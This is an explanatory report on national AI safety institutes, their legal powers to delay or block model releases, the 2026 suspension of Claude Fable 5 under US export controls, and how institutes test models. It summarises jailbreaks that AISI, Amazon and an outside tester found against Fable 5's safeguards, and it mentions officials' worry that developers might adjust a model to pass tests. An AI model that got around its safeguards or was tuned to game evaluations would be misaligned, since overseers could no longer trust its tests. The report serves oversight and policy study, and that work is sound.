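# AI Safety Institutes: Their Mandates, the Power to Block Deployment, and the Comparison with Product-Safety Regulators

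## What AI safety institutes are and what it means to block a deployment

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain founded the first one in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. An institute may find a model dangerous before its release, but it usually has no legal means to stop the release.

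The American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, after Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the launch version. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, AISI needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model round its safeguards, that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days its testers could get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but never to complete a long attack. These results fall well short of showing that the model was dangerous, and AISI described them as interim and the testing window as compressed. Still, a week after the launch, a member of the House of Lords asked ministers to give AISI the statutory power it lacked to delay or prevent such releases. The minister replied that each sector's regulators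 were best placed to deal with the risks, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

By then Fable 5 was already offline, for a reason unrelated to AISI. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had found another jailbreak. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and restored general access to Fable 5 only on 1 July. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could also do everything the Amazon technique exposed. Whether or not Anthropic is right, a government department had used trade law to stop the product worldwide three days after launch, while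 AISI, which had the testing expertise, could only report its findings.

### Where the institutes came from

The British government announced its institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was a permanent version of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that had spent four months learning to evaluate models inside government. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also announced partnerships with a new American institute and with Singapore. Around the summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily promised to let the British institute examine their newest models before release. By May 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), three of the four major developers had not given the institute the access it had asked for.

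The UK government deliberately left its AI Safety Institute without the legal power to block a deployment. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out three functions for the institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The department had a technical reason for these limits as well as a political one, since it warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to confirm that its safeguards worked.

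The American institute was set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It soon worked with the British institute, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes their joint test of a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore among the countries that set up institutes following Britain's example, and Australia has since set up one too.

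In 2025 both founding institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and gained a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, according to a minister's statement to Parliament on 24 February (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The legal footing did not change. In October 2025 another minister still described AISI's work with developers as a "voluntary collaboration" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), though by then it had tested more than 30 models.

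### Institute, standards body, regulator, auditor

Arguments about blocking AI models often run together four kinds of body that can do quite different things.

A technical institute measures and advises. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most complete example. It is a directorate of a government department, with more than 100 technical staff and, by its own account, £66 million a year in funding. It has the skill to find problems but currently has no authority to make a company fix them.

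A standards body writes down agreed methods, definitions and thresholds, such as how to grade the severity of a jailbreak. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a large customer requires them. CAISI combines standards work with testing, since it tests models from inside the US standards agency. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both backed some form of American AI standards body. Such a body could operate without the power to stop a release.

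A regulator has the power under statute to give orders to companies that never agreed to cooperate, and to penalise them if they disobey. Some regulators already have some power over AI developers. Britain's data protection authority, for example, has said it is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after the security incidents of 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But it enforces data protection law, and has no general mandate to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

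A private auditor examines a model under contract, often for the developer, and its sanction is to withhold a favourable opinion. Outside firms do find weaknesses. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's external testers, took five days to get a Claude model behind an early version of Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that such organisations help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A firm that depends on the developer for data, computing power and fees is also badly placed to defy it.

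Proposals from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, show how much these distinctions matter. In 2024 it wanted Parliament to give blocking powers to AISI and the sector regulators. By July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene after harm.

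### Frontier models and the stages of deployment

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model qualifies, which matters much more for a law than for a research programme. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI relies on a classified threshold, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, where the operator offers the system to others, brought in at least $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new model offered to others could therefore fall outside the law at launch, because it would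 have no revenue from the previous year.

The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. A government that keeps one company's model off the market may therefore delay access to similar capabilities by a matter of months, which could be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

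Deployment means putting a model to use, and it happens in stages. Developers do not always go through all of them.

*Internal use* comes first, when only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. It is easy to overlook because nothing has gone on sale, but the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI evaluation that used an unreleased model. A rule that applied only at public launch would have taken effect too late to prevent that breach.

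The developer may next give the model to *selected partners*. About 200 organisations had access to Claude Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing before the public could use anything comparable. Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, one for trusted partners and one for general use. An authority could sensibly allow the partner configuration and forbid the general one.

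A *public service* is open to any customer, but the model stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can add safeguards, cut off a user or shut down the whole service, as Anthropic did in June.

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. An order to the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. People can also remove the safeguards, so the model's safety depends almost entirely on what happens before publication.

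### The range of powers

A power to block is legal authority to prevent, delay, suspend or reverse a deployment against the developer's will. The table lists this power and several weaker ones, roughly from mildest to most forceful.

| Power of the authority | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Ask for information | Nothing; it may answer or decline |
| Demand information | Hand over documents and test results, or face a penalty |
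| Demand access | Let officials run and test the model itself |
| Publish a warning | Nothing in law, though it may have to answer to worried customers |
| Impose a standstill period | Hold the release until a fixed time has passed |
| Attach conditions | Make the required changes, such as stronger safeguards or fewer users, and keep to them |
| Refuse approval | Keep the model off the market until the authority says yes |
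| Suspend | Halt a deployment already under way until the authority lifts the order |
| Recall | Withdraw, repair or refund what it has already supplied |

Most institutes work at the top of the table. The difference between asking for access and demanding it matters when companies' cooperation is in doubt, as it was in September 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. But AISI had no right to insist on it, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

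That episode also complicates the ranking, because a request from a government that has just taken two models offline carries more weight than one from an institute, even if neither creates a legal duty. The June executive order provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that the arrangement nonetheless shares most of the faults of an approval regime, including political favouritism and legal uncertainty. They have a point about pressure, but a company that gives in to it is in a different legal position from one that disobeys an order.

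The power to demand information is also more limited than the power to demand the model itself. The US Defense Production Act, a wartime mobilisation law, lets the government obtain testimony and inspect a company's books, but an analysis in Lawfare concludes that the Act does not clearly cover compelled disclosure of a model. Access to a model can also be partial. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluators could usually send prompts to a model and read its replies but could not see its training data, which meant they could say little about dangers nobody had thought to test for.

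AISI can already publish its findings. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had released *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported a clear advance in simulated multi-step attacks. Publication doesn't oblige the developer to do anything, but it can help a hospital or a bank prepare, and it makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody knew about the risk.

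The standstill period is the first of these powers that blocks deployment in the strict sense, and legislators tend to combine the powers from that point on. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would impose a standstill followed by conditions. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30 more, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. The AI Kill Switch Act instead provides for suspension, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident.

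Of the powers regulators have over physical goods, recall is the hardest to apply to AI models. The developer of a hosted model can repair it for every user at once by changing the service. Anthropic did something like this in June, when it trained a new classifier (an automated filter on requests and replies) that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The developer of an open-weight model may have no way to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

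### Three questions about any blocking power

Laws described as letting a government "block" a model can differ greatly in whether the power applies before or after release, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens if the authority does not respond.

An authority that acts before release has to rely on test results and forecasts, while one that acts afterwards can learn from incidents but may be too late to prevent harm to people. Powers exercised after sale are most often compared to those of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for dangerous consumer goods. The CPSC does not generally approve products in advance, but it can seek the recall of those that turn out to be hazardous.

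Whoever bears the burden of proof must show that a product is safe, or that it is unsafe, and loses the case if they cannot. Drug companies bear this burden. They must provide evidence of safety and efficacy, and the regulator makes the final decision. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the American think tank Third Way, would bar the public release of any model that fails a mandatory review. The effect of an inconclusive test would then depend on who bears the burden. The test would keep the model off the market if the developer must prove safety, but let it through if the government must prove danger. Inconclusive tests are common in this field, as AISI's two days with Fable 5 suggest, so the choice of who bears the burden may decide more cases than the test results do.

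The regulator's silence gets the least attention of the three. Under a drug-style approval rule, a product has to wait until the authority approves it. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer could deploy if the government failed to finish its review in the time allowed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations, under which CAISI could not block a model and developers could ship once a deadline had passed. It argues that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to do the work. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. A legislature could weaken a law with this kind of deadline by cutting the evaluator's staff, without changing the law itself.

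## Mandates and legal powers in force

In most countries, the officials who test advanced AI models cannot block their deployment. Blocking a model would require using a law written for another purpose, such as export control or data protection. The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can examine a general-purpose model, and the Commission can then have it taken off the market.

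### United Kingdom

Ministers created the UK's AI Security Institute by administrative decision, without an Act of Parliament, and could close it the same way. Besides its budget and technical staff, the institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing and over £15 million to grant to outside researchers. However, it can access unreleased models only if their developers consent.

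When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he also narrowed its remit. It would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its research still extends well beyond conventional security to whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether they can manipulate people, and how society can withstand their spread into critical sectors.

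Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. By the summer of 2026 the Labour government had introduced no such bill. It had also told the Lords that June that sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks, which made one seem less likely.

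Even if ministers had kept the promise, AISI would have had no power to stop a developer from releasing a model after testing. Binding agreements would have secured its access to models. That might have helped in September 2026, when American developers withheld new models for 17 days at the White House's request, although an American company may well obey its own government first.

Other British authorities can stop AI companies from doing particular things. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to cut off an online service that breaches the Online Safety Act. Ministers can block the sale of an AI company under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. A model that was very good at designing cyberattacks could fall outside all of these powers if it handled personal data lawfully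 and stayed with its original owner.

### United States: the institute

The American institute has no statute of its own either. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but the institute remained. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. Its tasks are to develop voluntary standards, run unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and assess foreign models.

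CAISI gets access to models through agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for making test results public.

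Congress may yet give CAISI a firmer basis by writing it into law. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In late November the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, still hoped to pass his AI legislation before the new Congress met in January. The plan included $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That is nearly seven times the $15 million budget that Third Way reports. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

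CAISI cannot stop a model, but the Commerce Department, which it belongs to, can. At a House hearing in July 2026, members asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, whether the bureau had done its own analysis before acting against Anthropic's models in June. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. An adviser and an enforcer can therefore be less separate in practice than they are formally. If CAISI's findings can lead to a licence requirement within days, developers have reason to be more guarded with CAISI's testers.

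### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under a previous draft, the government would have asked developers for 90 days' access to new models before release. The signed version cut this to 30 days, which Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) treated as a concession to the industry.

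Section 1 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a policy of working with the private sector and avoiding "overly burdensome regulation".

Section 2, which has the longest list of tasks, covers cyber defence. It requires the military and civilian agencies to strengthen their own systems, mostly within 30 days. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Much of the order is therefore meant to get powerful models to defenders quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a system for holding models back.

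Section 3 covers model release and gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) share the lead.

Under section 3(a) they must build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

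Section 3(b) calls for the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, not before public release, as press accounts often say. The government therefore sees the model first and selected companies see it next. The order does not specify how much later the public gets access. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would comply. Section 3 does not provide for what happens if the government finds something alarming during that period.

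Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not stop an agency from using another source of authority, and section 5 expressly preserves whatever powers departments already have by law. Section 5 also denies everyone any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought the government was misusing the 30 days could not sue under the order.

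Section 4 tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new crime.

The Congressional Research Service found several gaps in this scheme. The order leaves agencies to define its central term, "covered frontier model". It provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any to run the clearinghouse. A major developer could also decline to take part.

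### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the signing, the government used a different law to impose a licence requirement on an AI model. Anthropic received the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered even the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It objected that if such a narrow flaw were generally grounds for recalling a widely used product, all new frontier releases would halt.

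The US government therefore caused the suspension, although its order covered only foreign users and Anthropic complied with a worldwide shutdown. Other evidence supports Anthropic's account. Lutnick signed the letter, Kessler defended it before Congress, and the Congressional Research Service says the administration required the suspension. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, calls it the first known use of export controls for this purpose.

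Lutnick lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic states that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view, it is unclear what assessment justified the order.

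Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Kessler testified that, unlike licence applications, such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and this one had not gone through interagency review. He declined to confirm press reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, but told the committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call."

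Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. To apply these powers to Fable 5, Commerce had to take three steps that lawyers question.

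It had to treat the model as a controlled technology. Earlier policy had targeted model weights, the trained parameters. The letter did not identify any controlled item that Fable 5 was needed to make or use.

It also had to treat access as an export. Users of Fable 5 receive answers but never see the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the power did not yet exist. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. The essay finds a close parallel in the existing rules,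 which do not treat showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

Finally, Commerce had to stretch a rule about the military intelligence services of named countries to cover every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for concern about such services, but knows of no precedent for a control this broad.

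An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Commerce withdrew the licence requirement the customer was challenging. The objections look strong, but they would have been little use to Anthropic on the evening of 12 June. In the short run, a legally doubtful power can stop a model as effectively as a sound one, because wilful violations of the export control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison and few companies would disobey an order in the hope that a judge later agreed with them.

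### Other American emergency powers

Lawyers have considered several other statutes, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets the President restrict dealings in which a foreign person has an interest once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury has used it to limit some cloud services to Russia, so it fits a hosted model better than export law does. But the Act forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers.

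A 2019 executive order on the technology supply chain lets the Commerce Department act against technology from foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review considers it a poor basis for the Fable order because the 2019 order was aimed at imports. By the same reasoning, it could be a suitable basis for keeping a Chinese company's model out of the United States. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to disclose its records, though probably not to hand over a model.

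Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route through export law. Commerce could publish a control in a holding category for items it has not yet classified, with technical thresholds that all developers could read. The control would cover hosted models only if the export rules also applied to remote access, but companies would know in advance which models might be restricted.

Export controls and the two foreign-threat powers are aimed at foreigners, a weakness largely separate from the legal arguments. The June order did not apply to American citizens, who lost access to Fable 5 only as a side effect. Once developers can reliably check nationality, the same order would leave a dangerous model available to anyone in the United States, including criminals.

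### The unpublished framework

The agencies met the 1 August deadline for the section 3(b) framework, and the White House called industry representatives to a meeting about it the following Tuesday, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish the text. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News found that it was still confidential by September, and that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its new Astra model, and called the process "productive".

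*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and considerable evidence supports this view. The government had just shown that it could take a leading model offline within hours. According to S&P Global, Kessler then told Congress that any company tempted to skip the voluntary process now knows his bureau has other ways to restrict its models. Companies seem to be following the process. On 26 June, before the framework was finished, another developer delayed the general launch of its new models at the government's request. It released them first to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. The developer described this as a short-term step and the surest way to a broader release within weeks.

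A developer who ignores the framework breaks no law, which is the argument against calling it licensing. That distinction matters for companies the government has little power over. A foreign developer, or one that publishes its weights before anyone in Washington notices, can act as though the framework did not exist. The distinction is less reassuring for a large American company with a hosted model, which has to weigh the chance of another letter and cannot look up the conditions for avoiding one.

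A statutory licence would normally come with published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. The present arrangement guarantees companies none of these. The secrecy may also favour firms that are already large. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would directly affect AISI.

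### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditing. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Administration officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December and announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

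Each company has agreed that by 31 December it will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies are to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance.

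Unlike Executive Order 14409, the accord covers controls on what a model does inside the company before any release, which is the stage at which the Hugging Face breach began. But the auditor works for the company, and the committee belongs to the company's board. The accord gives nobody in government the right to stop a model that the auditor reports is unsafe.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, which the Commission does through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) is in this category. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the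 systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider does not need approval before releasing the model.

A case can begin with the AI Office's own monitoring of compliance. Companies that build on a model can also complain about its provider under Article 89. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert under Article 90 if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union.

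The Commission can then demand documents and information under Article 91. Before it does, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider that refuses the demand or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

If the documents don't settle the matter, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through an API or by deeper technical means, including the source code. Britain's AISI may have more experience of testing, but it has no power to require such access.

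Article 93 gives the Commission the power to block a model. The Commission may require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that does not comply can face a fine. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

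Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to restriction, withdrawal or recall, which are harsher. Like any measure under the article, they need only be "necessary and appropriate". The text doesn't settle whether they require as much evidence, and the first provider to face a recall would surely raise the point. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for an added safeguard, since EU measures must be proportionate.

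Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that other EU product law gives to manufacturers. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to reply before it acts. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. A European order against Fable 5 could therefore have been almost as quick as the American one, but Anthropic would have had a right to the reasons and to a prompt review.

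Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, so its power to block deployment depends on the provider wanting to avoid a fine or keep its European business.

The duties on providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began only four months ago, and a contested case could easily take longer than that, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use Article 93.

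The Act also largely does not cover research and testing done before a provider places a model on the Union market. Article 93 would therefore be hard to apply to an internal evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

A European regulator stopped an AI service before the AI Act existed. In the spring of 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks while it changed its privacy notices and age checks. In both this case and that of Fable 5, the authority acted at once under a law that was not about AI, and the company withdrew the whole service. However, only the Italian regulator used its law for the purpose legislators had given it.

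### Seven other countries

Japan set up its institute in 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but contains no penalties.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides a statutory basis for the country's AI safety institute, which is part of a state research centre. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power must assess and reduce the risks, and the science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which might not deter a large developer from launching a model.

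The institutes in Singapore, Canada and Australia do research and advise, but cannot compel a developer to do anything. Singapore's is part of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada founded its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, a few weeks before its main AI bill lapsed in Parliament. Australia announced an institute within its industry department in late 2025.

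India's institute is a network of universities and other partners under a government AI programme. In March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested models, but it dropped the demand about two weeks later. The government can still block online services under section 69A of the Information Technology Act on grounds such as national security and public order, and it used this power to ban TikTok in 2020. It could use the same power to block a hosted model, but not copies of an open-weight one.

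China comes closest to requiring pre-market approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms, and in practice it registers with the internet regulator before a public launch. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The technical standard behind the assessment lists politically forbidden content first among the risks, so a foreign observer can learn little from a pass about whether a model could help with a cyberattack. China's counterpart to the institutes, an association of research bodies formed in 2025, has no part in these decisions.

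### The international network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The network cannot give orders to its members or companies, and it does not entitle one member to see a model that a developer has shown to another.

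The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Country or union | Testing body and its legal basis | Access to models | Who can stop a model, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI, part of a ministry; no statute | Voluntary | Nobody on grounds of dangerous capability; other regulators for breaches of their own laws |
| United States | CAISI, part of NIST; no statute of its own. The NSA designates covered models under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Commerce Department, by requiring an export licence; legal basis disputed |
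| European Union | AI Office, under the AI Act | Compulsory, backed by fines | European Commission, under Article 93, for models on the EU market |
| Japan | Institute within a public agency | Voluntary | No power specific to AI models |
| South Korea | Institute with a basis in the AI Basic Act | Voluntary for the institute; the ministry can investigate | Science ministry, for violations of the Act; very low fines |
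| Singapore | Institute at a university | Voluntary | No power specific to AI models |
| Canada | Institute set up by the government; no statute | Voluntary | No power specific to AI models |
| India | Network under a government programme | Voluntary | Government, by blocking an online service under section 69A |
| Australia | Institute within a ministry; no statute | Voluntary | No power specific to AI models |
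| China | Association of research bodies; the internet regulator runs the assessments | Compulsory for covered public services | Internet regulator, before launch or afterwards |

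## How institutes test models and what they have found

Outside the European Union, an institute can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The developer also controls which version the testers get and how long they have it. Even so, Britain's AISI published some alarming results in 2026. Developers have fixed faults that institutes found, but there is no well-documented case of a developer delaying or limiting a release because of an institute's finding.

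### From the agreement to the published result

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows how the process works, because the institute published two rounds of results, in April and May 2026.

The agreement behind it dates to 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise the government "early or priority access" to their models. Nobody had settled what that meant. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them study the models' internal workings. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request when they realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

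They also worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. AISI's testers would not type classified information into a model. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, on the assumption that a model able to design advanced experiments with the harmless virus could also do so with the dangerous one.

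Under one such arrangement, Anthropic gave AISI a checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version of the model saved during its development.

AISI also needs developers to switch off their safeguards for many tests. Developers normally run classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks, and testers learn little from a blocked request about what the model could do for someone who got past the classifiers. The safeguards stay on when AISI is testing the safeguards themselves, as in its attempts to jailbreak Claude Fable 5.

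The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses the tasks. The simpler ones are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of data. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. Each exercise tests only a few skills, but a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

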